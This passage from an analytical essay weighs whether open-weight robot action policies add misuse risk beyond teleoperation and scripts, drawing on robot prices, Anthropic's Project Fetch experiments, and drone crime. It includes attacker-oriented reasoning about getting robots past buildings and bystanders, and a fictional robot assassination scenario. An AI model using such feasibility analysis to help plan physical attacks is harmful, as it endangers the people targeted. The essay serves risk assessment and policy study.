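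Prices continued to fall in 2026. Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026) reports that in June Unitree cut the starting price of the R1 by a quarter, from 39,900 to 29,900 yuan. A competitor, Noetix, sells a small humanoid for 9,998 yuan, less than $1,500. Larger humanoids are also getting cheaper. TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026) relays a manufacturer's claim that a humanoid capable of practical work now costs less than about $15,000, though "practical work" could mean many things.

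The price trend for research arms is less clear. WiredWorkers also lists the Franka at 22,500 on its German-language page, but neither listing is dated, so the two prices don't show whether the cost has risen or fallen. Buyers who can accept a less capable arm have a cheaper option. TechNode's *Unitree launches a seven-axis dexterous arm starting at RMB9,900* (2026) describes an arm that costs about $1,450, lifts 2 kilograms, reaches 65 centimetres and weighs 5.5 kilograms. Prices for hobby arms had little room to fall, since *Hugging Face Launches the SO-101, an Upgraded Low-Cost 3D-Printable Autonomous Robot Arm* put the parts at about $130 when the design came out.

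Not every new robot is cheaper than the last. In November 2026 Unitree launched a robot dog for 43,900 yuan, well above the price of a basic Go2, and took 1,000 orders on the first day, according to Global Times' *Unitree’s first consumer-grade robotic dog priced at 43,900 yuan* (2026). The robot is a celebrity-themed collectible, so its price is weak evidence of what legged hardware costs.

Falling prices have given more people access to humanoid robots, but the cheaper models are still weak. In early 2025, *Humanoid Robot Price Break* described the G1 as a $16,000 machine that could carry up to 5 pounds (2.3 kilograms) for two hours on a battery. The R1 costs about a third as much, but its arms lift about 2 kilograms and its battery lasts about an hour.

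### Whom the hardware stops

People who call hardware a barrier may mean that robots cost too much, that buying one leaves a trail, or that the robot can't do what an attacker wants, and each of these obstacles stops different people.

Cost stops people who act on impulse or have almost no money, but not a patient person with a few hundred dollars. The parts listed in XLeRobot's *Bill of Material*, for a home-built robot with two arms on a wheeled base, cost about $660 in the United States, before 3D printing, tools, shipping and tax. On price alone, Righetti and Boulanin are right that commercial parts put a robot within reach of any motivated individual. Someone may not need the full price, since Robotics Center leases robots by the month or quarter.

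Cost still limits how many attempts an attacker can make. The attacker in the earlier example who starts eleven robots at once would pay nearly $64,000 for programmable Go2s at 4GLTEMall's price. An armed group could afford that, but most lone attackers could not, and any attacker who left the robots behind would lose much of the money.

A purchase record deters people who hope to avoid getting caught. Unitree asks online buyers for a phone number and an email address, and tells them to cooperate with customs before they receive the robot. Buyers of the EDU version, which is the best suited to running a downloaded policy, have to contact sales staff, who may remember them. If the robot is left at the scene, investigators can trace its parts, and perhaps a serial number, back to a seller.

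None of this deters someone who expects to be caught or doesn't care whether they are. The deterrent is also weakening as robots become ordinary goods. The Beijing government's *Say Hi to Robot Buddies!* (2026) announced Unitree's first directly operated shop in May, and its *Here Comes World's First Unitree Store* says visitors can order by scanning a QR code and collect the robot in person. The purchase may still leave a payment record, but it would be one of thousands.

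Purchases of hobby arms are even harder to trace. In the essay for Hugging Face, Palma compares robotics with biology, where the most effective controls screen and log orders for synthetic DNA. That comparison suits a finished humanoid better than a hobby arm like the SO-101, because small motors and plastic filament have many other uses and a seller can't tell from an order what the buyer plans to build.

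A robot's physical limits constrain every attacker, although more money buys a more capable robot. Unitree's A2, a larger quadruped, walks for three hours with a 25-kilogram load, according to Robotics 24/7's *Unitree releases R1 humanoid, A2 quadruped robots*. RobotShop's *Unitree A2 Robotic Dog* lists it at $31,900, including US tariffs. Cheaper robots' limits rule out most harms that take strength or stamina. An R1 won't break down a door or overpower an adult, and SemiAnalysis reports that people in the industry don't regard Unitree's humanoids as useful beyond entertainment and research.

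But the limits are a poor guide to harms that take little force. A robot that can lift two kilograms can lift a container of boiling water, as well as many other things that are hot, sharp or fragile. Even the small R1 can hurt someone by accident. Unitree warns owners to keep a safe distance at all times because of the robot's "immense power output".

### Getting to the target

Suppose the attacker now owns a Go2, and the intended victim lives on the second floor of a block of flats.

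A Unitree Go2 robot dog has no hand to open the closed front door of an apartment building. If it follows a resident inside, it still has to climb the stairs or take the lift, and it can't press the lift button. CRK's specifications give it a maximum climbing height of 15 or 16 centimetres, and many household stairs have taller steps. When iFixit, a repair company, tried one on stairs for *Unitree Go2 Is A Relatively Affordable Robot Dog. But Is It Repairable?*, it could "sort of" manage them, and the testers later found a crack across the inside of its neck. Meanwhile, its battery is running down, and any neighbour who finds it odd can pick it up or film it.

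A guard would have less trouble stopping a robot than a human intruder. A person can claim to be visiting a friend or delivering a parcel, but a robot's presence has to seem plausible before anyone questions it. Few people would hesitate to tip over a robot, though they may hesitate to grab a person.

A humanoid with hands might open the door and press the button, if its policy could do both in an unfamiliar building. But it would cost far more than a Go2, and a locked door would still stop it.

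A person can easily get past most of these obstacles. People can climb stairs, turn handles, carry heavy bags, talk their way past a reception desk and change the plan when something goes wrong. The access premise therefore holds for most crimes inside a building, because a robot is a worse intruder than an attacker who is willing to go in person.

A robot lets its owner stay away from the target. Someone who fears arrest or injury, or who lives far away, might accept a much lower chance of success in exchange. The difficulty of getting access to the target is therefore least likely to deter cautious attackers. The record of buying the robot matters most to this group. Someone still has to bring the robot to the neighbourhood, because its battery lasts only an hour or two, which is too short for a long walk.

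Many targets are in public places such as pavements, parks and shopping centres, where a robot needs nobody's permission to get close to people. iFixit's testers also sent their Go2 to fetch coffee from a shop down the street. The only remaining obstacle in such places is that passers-by notice the robot.

### How experts rated burglar robots in 2019

In February 2019 University College London held a two-day workshop on AI and future crime. Its 31 participants came from universities, business, police, defence and government, and most worked in Britain. They rated 18 categories of crime that AI might make possible within about 15 years. One category was "burglar bots", small autonomous robots that enter through a letterbox or cat flap to fetch keys or open the door for a human burglar.

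Small groups sorted the crimes on four scales: harm to victims, gain to the criminal, achievability, and how hard the crime would be to defeat. The organisers then combined the averages:

threat = min(achievability + difficulty of defeat, harm + gain)

Because the ranking uses the smaller sum, a crime ranks high only if it is both likely to succeed and seriously harmful. Very feasible crimes that do little damage rank near the bottom, as do devastating ones that nobody could carry out.

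Burglar bots were in the low group. The participants considered them more achievable than most robot crimes because the task is narrow, but expected little harm or gain because the bots help with only one burglary at a time. A cage behind the letterbox would also stop them. Driverless vehicles used as weapons were in the high group, partly because one person could launch several attacks at once. The participants expected the street barriers that stop ordinary cars to work against these too.

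The low rating ranks the crime against others and doesn't measure its risk. The sorting method forced each group to spread the crimes along a scale, so "low" means less worrying than forged video or tailored phishing. The participants also tended to rate severe harm to one person below lesser harm to many, which lowers the rating of almost anything a single robot could do. The ratings also date from 2019, when nobody could download a general-purpose action policy.

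Better policies since then would raise the achievability score, but burglar bots ranked near the bottom for other reasons. A letterbox cage works equally well against a robot with a better policy. The small scale of the crime is the reason most likely to stop holding, because it depends on each burglary taking about as much of the criminal's time and money as the last.

### Robots that look as if they belong

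The access premise relies heavily on people noticing a robot that doesn't belong there. In 2018, a group of AI and security researchers wrote a fictional incident report showing how that could fail. A cleaning robot enters the underground car park of a government ministry at night. It is the same make as the ministry's own cleaning robots, so nobody objects when it follows two of them into a service lift and parks beside them. The next day it cleans alongside the others until it recognises a minister, then approaches and carries out a fatal attack.

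Almost every barrier fails here because the robot is common. The building already lets cleaning robots use the lift, and the staff see this one doing the usual work. The purchase can't be traced to the buyer, who paid cash for a make that local shops sell by the hundreds every week. The robot's strength matters little because the harm comes from something hidden inside it. The one remaining obstacle, which the story doesn't mention, is that many countries restrict the materials such an attack would need, and buying a robot doesn't help the attacker get them.

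The scenario also requires very capable software. The robot has to find its way through an unfamiliar building, do a plausible job for hours and pick out one person, all without help. A remote operator could supply some of that skill but would have to stay connected and attentive throughout. The disguise works either way, because it depends on the robot's body rather than its weights.

A ministry could defend against this fairly cheaply by giving each of its robots an electronic pass, as it does with staff, and setting its lifts not to run for a robot without one. People who manage buildings that have only just acquired robots may not have thought of this yet.

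A hospital or large hotel where delivery robots run all day is harder to defend. It has many visitors, several suppliers may bring in their own machines, and nobody pays attention to a passing robot. The building may also have been adapted for robots. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a laboratory for the safety of physical AI, argue that once machines do most of the physical work in a sector, people redesign its spaces around them, and say this has already happened in warehouses and ports. Level floors, wide automatic doors and radio-controlled lifts would remove most of the obstacles that stopped the Go2.

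Warehouses and ports are weaker examples of the danger because fences and badge checks keep most outsiders away. The change matters more in places open to the public. Even there, it mainly reduces a robot's disadvantage compared with a human intruder, who could always use the doors and the lift.

### What weakens as robots spread

Humanoid robots are far too rare to pass unnoticed in most places. China shipped 14,400 of them in 2025, and the highest forecast that China Daily reports for 2026 is 200,000. Even if all 200,000 stayed in China, there would be only one for about every 7,000 people. Cleaning and delivery robots blend in much more easily, but they usually have no hands.

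As robots become more common, the barriers that depend on their rarity should weaken first. Prices fall, a purchase no longer stands out, bystanders stop paying attention and buildings become easier for robots to move through. Payload and battery life depend on better engineering, and a locked door works however many robots there are. Little of this depends on open weights. If a hotel buys twenty delivery robots that run closed software, another robot there will be less conspicuous, whatever controls it.

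Suppose that, in the invented example, the spread of robots raises the hardware figure from 0.5 to 0.9 and site access from 0.3 to 0.5. The probability that teleoperation succeeds triples to 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.189. The most that a flawless policy could add also triples, from 0.087 to 0.45 − 0.189 = 0.261. But a policy as clumsy and hard to set up as the one in the example succeeds with a probability of only 0.018, so attackers still prefer teleoperation. Releasing that policy's weights therefore still adds no risk, and withholding them would not have prevented the increase.

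## The engineering effort needed to make a policy work

In the invented example, an attacker who has already got a robot to the target has only a 0.1 chance of making a downloaded policy work on that robot. The chance is low because of the third premise, that publishing the weights leaves most of the engineering to the user.

### From the download to a working robot

To make a robot arm put a mug on a tray, an owner who has downloaded π0.5 still needs a suitable computer, a connection to the robot, cameras in the right places, demonstrations of the task, fine-tuning, testing, and a way to repair the system when something changes.

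The computer is the easiest of these to put a figure on. For its published code, Physical Intelligence lists the memory that a graphics card needs:

| Use | Memory | Example card |
|---|---|---|
| Running the policy | Over 8 GB | RTX 4090 |
| Light fine-tuning | Over 22.5 GB | RTX 4090 |
| Full fine-tuning | Over 70 GB | A100 (80 GB) or H100 |

The computing hardware needed to fine-tune and run a policy would not stop a determined person with a few thousand dollars. Light fine-tuning, also called LoRA, leaves the published weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of numbers added to them, which a high-end gaming card can handle. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights and takes a data-centre card or several smaller cards. A robot that walks around also has to carry its computer or depend on a radio link. Jetson AI Lab's *OpenPi π₀.₅ on Jetson Thor* covers running the policy on a computer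 built for robots, with up to 128 GB of memory. For Praxis-1, Runway also points users to a company that runs the model on its own servers.

Connecting the policy to the robot means writing a program that reads the joint angles and camera pictures and sends commands in the form the controller accepts. Physical Intelligence supplies example code for this, so someone whose robot appears in the examples has little left to write. For an unusual robot, the job can take days. The camera pictures also need to show the scene roughly as those in the training data did. π0.5 can perform badly when only the view from the wrist changes, as Hwang and colleagues' gripper tests showed.

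The next requirement is demonstrations, which are recordings of the robot doing the task. When it released π0, the predecessor of π0.5, Physical Intelligence (2025) reported that 1 to 20 hours of recordings had been enough for a variety of tasks in its experiments. The company had developed π0 for its own robots, and it told users that it didn't expect every attempt on other robots to succeed.

Fine-tuning mostly involves following instructions. NVIDIA's instructions for GR00T N1, an early model in the GR00T series, are to convert the recordings to a standard format, run a script that checks them, run the training script, connect the fine-tuned model to the robot's controller, and measure how often the robot succeeds. Measuring success is the slow step because somebody has to put the objects back in place after every attempt.

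Teleoperation needs a connection to the robot and usually a camera, but not the large graphics card, the demonstrations, the fine-tuning or most of the testing. Most of the work is therefore needed only to make a policy work, and the argument that open weights add little marginal risk depends on this.

People usually record training demonstrations by teleoperating the robot through the task. A person who can supply an hour of good recordings has therefore already made the robot do the task dozens of times by remote control. The trained policy lets that person leave the robot unattended or run several robots at once, but it doesn't make a new kind of act possible.

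A user can avoid much of this work by buying the robot that the developer used, which in this case means paying for a research arm. Physical Intelligence also published versions of π0 that it had already fine-tuned for DROID, a standard laboratory setup built around a Franka arm. Researchers at the University of Montreal, the University of Washington, KAIST and elsewhere ran them in places that never appeared in the training data. Physical Intelligence describes these as the first models to follow instructions successfully in entirely new environments on that setup. But the versions for ALOHA, a cheaper two-armed setup, "might be quite sensitive" to how the owner has assembled the robot.

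### Why a working policy stops working

A policy that passes its tests may fail a month later in the same room. Jayaraj calls the cause "site drift", a growing mismatch between the robot that passed its acceptance test and the robot now at work. Somebody knocks a camera, the gripper's pads soften, the fixture that holds the part shifts by a few millimetres, or dirt builds up over weeks. The policy may be unchanged, but the task no longer matches its training data as closely.

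A technician then has to find out which of these changes caused the failure. According to Jayaraj, the team usually starts by comparing the last good cycle with the failed one, looking at the arm's position, the current its motors drew and the fixture around the part. A camera may show that the gripper missed but not why. Repairs can also cause new faults. Smoothing the commands makes the motion look cleaner but can delay it, so that a foot or tool arrives late.

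Jayaraj concludes that robotics will have its equivalent of Llama, the downloadable language model that many software teams built on, only when another team can adapt a policy to its own robot, deploy it for a customer, and still know weeks later what failed. The article is an experienced engineer's account and gives no failure rates, but it is still the best description here of the engineering work that remains after downloading a policy.

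A factory needs thousands of good cycles in a row, so a robot that fails one time in fifty may be worthless to it, whereas someone who wants to hurt a person once doesn't need that reliability. Jayaraj's argument therefore shows that open policies are far from ready for factories, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker couldn't use them.

An attacker would usually have to set up and test the robot somewhere other than the target. Moving it there would change the light, the furniture and the floor in a single afternoon, so the policy would have to work in conditions that differ from those in testing. A factory's technicians can stop the line and compare logs, but an attacker in someone else's building probably wouldn't get a second visit.

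### GR00T 2 and the falling cost of a new task

The effort needed to teach a policy a new task has fallen quickly. In November 2026, NVIDIA reported tests of GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the target robot had never performed. The model succeeded 40% of the time on average with no demonstrations, according to 易. Docca reports that the average was 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five. The five demonstrations took less than three minutes of robot time in total, and the fine-tuning took about half an hour on one RTX 5090, a gaming card.

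Three minutes is 20 to 400 times shorter than the 1 to 20 hours that Physical Intelligence mentioned in early 2025. The true improvement is smaller, or at least harder to state, because the two companies used different robots and tasks. The tasks were also short, since five demonstrations in three minutes averaged at most 36 seconds each. And the three minutes cover only the new task. 易 notes that the model still needs some general movement data from the target robot to adapt to its body, which the owner must supply once per robot rather than once per task.

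NVIDIA's announcement gives the result without demonstrations in another form, as 40 of 50 tasks completed "at least once". A reader could easily take this for a success rate of 80%, but it counts tasks rather than attempts. A task on which the robot failed nine times and then succeeded counts the same as one on which it never failed. If a policy succeeds with probability p on each attempt and gets n independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

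1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A policy that succeeds on only 20% of attempts would complete about 89% of tasks "at least once" if given ten independent attempts at each. More attempts would raise that share without any improvement in the policy.

If NVIDIA's two figures come from the same attempts, GR00T 2 had no successes on ten of the fifty tasks, so its success rate on the other forty must have averaged 0.40 × 50 ÷ 40 = 0.50 to bring the overall average to 40%. It therefore succeeded about half the time on tasks it could do without demonstrations, but nobody could have known beforehand which ten tasks it would fail every time.

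The chance of succeeding at least once matters most for someone who can try again unnoticed, but the average success rate is the better guide for someone who gets only one attempt because a failure would spill the boiling water or alert the victim. Longer acts are harder still. If an act requires five such tasks in a row and failures are independent, the chance that all five succeed is about 1% at an average success rate of 40%, 18% at 71% and 77% at 95%.

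NVIDIA has also reduced the need to operate a robot in order to teach it. One robot learned to place and wet the filter paper in a laboratory funnel from demonstrations by people, with no teleoperated examples of that task, and succeeded 65% of the time. A YAM arm assembled a toy truck 60% of the time after learning only from a person using a handheld gripper. These rates are modest, but they weaken the earlier point that anyone able to supply demonstrations can already teleoperate the robot through the task, since a person can demonstrate a task with a handheld gripper without knowing how to connect to a robot.

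Some of the reliability comes from outside the action policy. In a longer assembly test with three kinds of toy, NVIDIA paired GR00T 2 with a reasoning model that planned the work, checked progress and responded when a part fell. The combination succeeded 97 or 98 times in 100 for each toy, compared with 71 to 84 for GR00T 2 alone. A person who downloads only the policy doesn't get that gain, though anyone with access to a capable general model might be able to reproduce it.

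### Thirty minutes of planks

Praxis-1 is a second example. Noble Machines adapted the model so that its legged humanoid could move planks in a warehouse. According to O'Shei (2026), in *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics*, Runway reported that thirty minutes of examples were enough for the robot to clear a disordered pile six times out of ten.

With only ten attempts, a true success rate from about 26% to 88% could plausibly produce six successes. Noble Machines also knows its own robot, had already solved the connection problem and was a launch partner of the model's developer. An outsider who downloaded the same weights would start without these advantages. Still, the result comes from a real robot doing a heavy, untidy task, and one person could record half an hour of examples in a morning.

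Runway also fine-tuned Praxis-1 for a Google robot that was absent from its training data, and reports 80% success in simulation. That supports the claim that the model adapts to new robot bodies, but the simulation doesn't test the work of getting a physical robot's connection running and setting up its cameras.

All of these figures come from developers or their partners, on legitimate tasks that they chose. A toy truck or a plank stays where it is, but a person moves, notices the robot and may push it over. The skill of carrying a mug transfers from a kitchen to an assault, as the example with boiling water showed, but a 95% success rate on objects that stay still doesn't. NVIDIA hasn't yet published the weights of GR00T 2, so strangers can't use the model to reproduce its results now, though they may soon be able to.

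Even with these deductions, the trend goes against the premise. Collecting data was one of the largest parts of the work of adapting a policy, and for short tasks it now takes minutes instead of hours. The remaining work is what Jayaraj describes, plus getting a computer and a robot to communicate.

### Two experiments with a robot dog

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tested how much a general AI model helps with that remaining work. For *Project Fetch* (2025), it recruited eight of its own researchers and engineers in August 2025. None had much experience with robots beyond a school Lego competition. Anthropic randomly split them into two teams of four and gave each team a four-legged robot and a day to work with it. Only one team could use Claude, while the other had internet access.

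The teams had to make the robot fetch a beach ball. They first steered it with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own computers to it, read data from its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write a program to drive it. Finally, they had to program it to find and retrieve the ball by itself.

The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without Claude completed six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Most of its advantage came in connecting to the robot. There are several ways to do this, and some of the advice online is wrong. The team without Claude believed some of this advice, gave up on the easiest method, and still had no connection by lunch. The organisers eventually gave it a hint. Once connected, that team wrote its driving program faster than the team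 with Claude did, though the program was clumsier to use.

Claude had made its team's robot easy to command, but the people still had to work out how far each command would move it. They told the robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, forgetting that the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser caught the robot and switched it off before it hit anyone.

Neither team got the robot to retrieve the ball autonomously. The team with Claude came close, with a robot that could find the ball, walk to it and push it around, but not bring it back.

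In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) reported a second phase in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked without the human team in three trials. Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had tested alone before the first experiment, couldn't even connect to the robot. In the new phase, a researcher still plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, approved the commands and told the model when to go on to the next task. The trials left out tasks that needed a person's hands on a controller.

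| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Four tasks that all completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Five tasks, including one that only two completed | Not completed | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Autonomous retrieval of the ball | No | No | No |

On the four shared tasks, the model was nearly 38 times as fast as the team without Claude and 19 times as fast as the team with Claude. Its three trials took similar amounts of time, apart from one slow attempt at detecting the ball.

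Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It got the robot into position behind the ball to push it back, but controlled the push too poorly to finish. People steering the robot by hand succeeded with practice, because they could see the ball roll off course and correct the next push. Ilie and colleagues report that a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, and they expect current models to succeed with more time and supporting software.

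The eight Anthropic employees in the first experiment worked in two teams, so it gives only one observation with Claude and one without. Anthropic adds that its staff use Claude every day, so losing it may have disoriented them more than it would other people, and that novices given Claude would need time to learn to use it. The second phase is easier to interpret because Claude went from being unable to connect to finishing the job in minutes, and chance can't explain so large a change, even in three trials. The improvement took less than a year, without any special effort to make Claude better at robotics.

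The tasks don't include everything needed to run an action policy. The robot dog came with its own walking controller, so the model only had to control where it went. Ilie and colleagues stress that none of the tasks involved developing a policy for the motors.

### Help that comes without open weights

The two experiments weaken the premise that making a policy work takes engineering effort, at least for the step where the novices lost the most time. Reading the sensors, sending commands and choosing among contradictory instructions used to require a robotics engineer or a long day of work. A general coding model can now do this on at least one popular robot in about ten minutes, without an open action policy.

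Coding models are starting to help with the rest of the work. Docca describes how the company MicroAGI fine-tuned GR00T 2 to swap network cables with a robot arm, using an automated process to build and calibrate the simulations in which the model practised. General models can also choose a robot's movements themselves. However, 易 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds per action in a simulated test, which is too slow for most tasks involving moving objects.

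This help makes the premise less true, because the engineering no longer takes an expert. But it lowers the barrier whether or not anyone publishes an action policy, and it does so for teleoperation too, because the driving program that the teams had to write is itself a means of remote control.

In the invented example, a good coding assistant might raise the chance of successful integration from 0.6 to 0.9 for teleoperation and from 0.1 to 0.5 for the policy. With the same hardware, access and execution figures as before, teleoperation succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.0945, up from 0.063, and the policy with probability 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.03. The danger rises by half, but the open weights account for none of the increase because attackers still prefer teleoperation.

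That holds only while teleoperation is more likely to succeed than the policy. If a much better policy had an execution figure of 0.9, and coding assistants improved until the integration figure was 0.9 for both methods, the policy would succeed with probability 0.1215 and its release would add 0.027 to the risk per attempt. Without the assistants, the same policy would have an integration figure of 0.1 and succeed with probability 0.0135, so its release would add no risk.

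In this second case the extra risk needs both the weights and the coding model, so any split of the risk between them is somewhat arbitrary. A developer deciding whether to publish has to consider better coding models. They account for some of the risk that would otherwise be attributed to the weights today, but they also make a future policy more likely to work for people who could never have set it up themselves.

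Anthropic could have Claude refuse dangerous requests, but that is a weak defence at this step because a request for help connecting a laptop to a robot looks the same whether the user wants to fetch a beach ball or hurt someone. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to hobbyists.

### What an uplift study would measure

The developers measured how well their policies perform, and Anthropic measured how much Claude helped, but neither measured how much a published action policy helps someone who wants to misuse a robot. The appropriate test is an uplift study, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a tool and compare the results. Anthropic has used this method extensively in its work on biological risk.

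A study of the risk added by open robot policy weights would need to give its comparison group the best realistic alternatives. All participants would get the same robot, the same amount of time, internet access, and software for teleoperating and scripting the robot. Half would also get the open weights and the code for fine-tuning them. If the comparison group got only a robot, the study would measure how useful the policy is overall, and the policy could look dangerous even if it added nothing to what people can already do with teleoperation or scripts.

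Access to the coding assistant should vary separately from access to the policy, with one group given neither tool, one only the assistant, one only the policy, and one both. Researchers could then see how much the weights and the assistant each contribute to the gain, and whether the two together do more than the sum of their separate effects, as in the invented example.

The tasks should be harmless but require the same abilities as a harmful act. Carrying a cup of cold water to a marked spot in a room the participants have never entered would test most of these abilities. The study should record how many people succeed, how long they take and how often the robot succeeds on its first attempt. It should also record how many robots one person can run unattended, since that is where teleoperation is weakest. Results should be reported separately for novices and experienced programmers, because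 a release could help one group a great deal and the other not at all.

Such a study would have to be far larger than Project Fetch. Suppose 20% of people succeed without the weights and 40% succeed with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 80 people with the weights and 80 without, all working individually. Forty people in each of the four groups would be enough to estimate the overall effect of the weights, but detecting whether the coding assistant changes that effect would take more.

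It is unclear whether anyone has run a study like this on an open robot policy. Project Fetch is the closest of the experiments described here, but Anthropic gave neither team an action policy. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle for small tasks. Forty hobby arms at $500 each come to $20,000, and fewer would be needed if participants took turns.

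## Teleoperation and scripted control as the baseline

In the invented example, attackers kept choosing teleoperation until the policy became much better at both integration and execution. The fourth premise extends that pattern to every attacker, and to scripts as well as teleoperation. This is plausible for an attack on one neighbour with a mug of boiling water, but less plausible when the attacker wants to use twenty robots or can't operate even one remotely.

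### Who chooses the movement, and when

In teleoperation, a person watches the robot, directly or through its cameras, and chooses each movement while the robot is working. In scripted control, a person chooses the movements beforehand and the robot follows the stored steps. With an action policy, a trained network chooses during the act. In the earlier notation, where Aₜ is the next set of actions, l the instruction, oₜ the camera image and qₜ the joint state at time t:

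- teleoperation: Aₜ = h(oₜ), where h is a person
- scripted control: Aₜ = s(t), where s is a stored list of movements
- action policy: Aₜ = π(l, oₜ, qₜ)

A pure script doesn't use the camera image. It sends the gripper to wherever the mug stood when somebody wrote the script. The demonstrations that Tai replayed in simulation were scripts of this kind, and most failed once the wrong settings shifted the arm's path.

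Practical scripts often include some feedback. A drone autopilot that flies between programmed waypoints measures the drone's position and corrects for wind. But it doesn't check its surroundings, so it will try to land even if a van is parked on the landing spot.

Teleoperation and scripted control can be combined. A person steering a robot dog chooses its direction while the robot's own controller places its feet. Someone teleoperating an arm has more to do, because they have to bring the gripper to a mug at the right height and angle, and may have to judge depth from a flat image.

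### How the methods compare

The entries below are judgements for an ordinary commercial robot, not measurements.

| | Teleoperation | Scripted control | Open action policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator skill | Low for a walking robot, higher for an arm or a fast drone | Programming, or recording a motion to replay | Set-up and fine-tuning, then little |
| Operator time | The whole act | Nearly all beforehand | Mostly beforehand, plus help after failures |
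| Distance | As far as the link reaches | Any, once the robot is in place | Any, once the robot is in place |
| Communications link | Essential throughout | None | None if the robot carries its own computer |
| Traceability | Robot, purchase record, live signal | Robot, purchase record, stored program | Robot, purchase record, fine-tuned weights |
| Adapting to surprise | Good | Poor | In between, and hard to predict |
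| Robots per person | Usually one | Many | Several, depending on how often they get stuck |

Teleoperation looks weakest as a substitute for open policy weights when it takes real skill. For *Crime by Drone* (2025), Ginn and Goodwin of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime asked serving Ukrainian drone pilots how organised criminals might use the skills pilots had learned in the war. They concluded that human expertise is still central to drone use. A gang needs pilots, engineers and people who can modify the software, and those people are harder to find than the parts. In October 2025, reports emerged of a Mexican cartel sending a member to Ukraine to learn to fly drones, which suggests that the skill is hard to pick up.

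Attack drones are among the hardest machines to operate remotely, and walking robots are among the easiest. The novices in Anthropic's Project Fetch steered a robot dog with the manufacturer's controller on their first day with it. Scripting a robot used to require a programmer, but coding models now write robot programs, so scripted control is becoming easier too.

The communications link is a harder problem to solve. Ginn and Goodwin report that most unmanned ground vehicles work only within about 10 kilometres of a control point, and that dips in the ground repeatedly break the signal. An aerial drone has a clearer path to its pilot but can crash after a few seconds without contact, whereas many ground vehicles have routines for handling a short loss of signal. These are military vehicles, and for an indoor robot the obstacles are walls rather than hills. Scripts and on-board policies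 don't need the link. This gives a policy an advantage over teleoperation, but a script offers the same advantage unless the scene is likely to change.

Police can also try to trace a live signal while the act is under way. Afterwards, investigators can look for serial numbers, location data and software on a captured machine, though Ginn and Goodwin note that damage and encryption often hinder this. Little of this changes when a policy controls the robot. The robot still has an owner and a purchase history, and its computer may hold weights that someone fine-tuned on recordings of their own kitchen.

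Human operators handle unexpected events best. When the beach ball rolled off course in Project Fetch, the drivers adjusted, whereas a script would have continued its planned movements and missed the ball.

### What people have done with drones

Most of the recorded misuse of remotely operated machines involves aircraft. Righetti and Boulanin describe how militaries came to use open software for civilian robots. The Robot Operating System, a free toolkit for building robots, now has a military version. Islamic State has also used open software with its drones. At the height of its drone programme in 2016 and 2017, the group reportedly carried out more than a hundred drone attacks in Iraq in one month, according to the Council of Europe's *Report on the emerging patterns of misuse of technology by terrorist actors* (2025).

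Open licences were never meant to prevent misuse. OpenUK's *Open source drone warfare and vibe coding on the battlefield* (2025) discusses ArduPilot, an open autopilot that Ukraine has used in the war and that Russia could also use. The licences for such software let anyone run it for any lawful purpose, as does Praxis-1's Apache licence.

Criminals use drones more often to carry and watch things than to attack people. Ginn and Goodwin list drug smuggling by Mexican cartels from 2010 and 130 drone incidents at US federal prisons between 2015 and 2019, a count that the Justice Department considers far too low. They expect smuggling and surveillance to remain the main uses. But in 2025, drug traffickers in Colombia used a drone to bring down a helicopter, killing all 12 officers on board.

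Righetti and Boulanin's examples show that armed groups could do a great deal of damage before anyone published a general-purpose action policy. The commercial drones of 2016 flew under a pilot's control or along programmed routes. This supports the fourth premise, because existing methods already make severe harm possible and a new method adds risk only if it improves on them. The support is limited to drones, since waypoints work well for flying to a point in open air but not for picking up an unfamiliar object in a cluttered room.

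Access to these methods is also spreading. *How open knowledge in cyberspace fuels drone weaponization* (2026), from the UN crime and justice research institute (UNICRI), describes how young people come across drone-building guidance online. In *The ungoverned sky*, Paterson and Khalil (2026) report a rapid increase in drone plots by domestic extremists. They think 3D printing, open design files and AI-assisted navigation are lowering the barriers to modifying drones. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022) that once somebody adapts a commercial drone's software for lethal use, the adapted software will inevitably spread around the world.

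The European record is a useful check on that claim, because software can be available in a place without anyone there using it to attack people. When the Council of Europe published its analysis in August 2025, terrorists in Europe had not yet adopted drones, despite years of official warnings and propaganda urging them to. Many attackers used knives or vehicles. The analysis attributes this partly to cost and the difficulty of making a drone a reliable weapon. Buying parts or practising might also attract police attention. The European threat comes mainly from lone individuals and small cells, who lack the money and division of labour of a group like Islamic State. Elsewhere, most successful drone attacks by armed groups involved groups with state links.

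(The picture may be changing. Ginn and Goodwin mention later arrests in Belgium over a planned drone attack on the prime minister.)

People who wanted to kill have mostly not used remote control, even though it was available, affordable and well documented. This supports the low-marginal-risk argument more strongly than any evidence about teleoperation's success rate. Ginn and Goodwin found the same pattern in organised crime, where gangs still employ hitmen. The baseline for a single violent act is often a person without a robot, and an open policy that only matched teleoperation would not lead that person to buy one. A policy good enough to remove the need for practice might lead a few more people to buy one, but it would not lower the robot's price or remove the record of the purchase.

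### Europol's observations and its scenarios

Europol, the EU's police agency, published *The Unmanned Future(s)* on 8 December 2025. The report mixes what police have already seen with imagined scenarios set in 2035, and some press coverage has not distinguished between the two.

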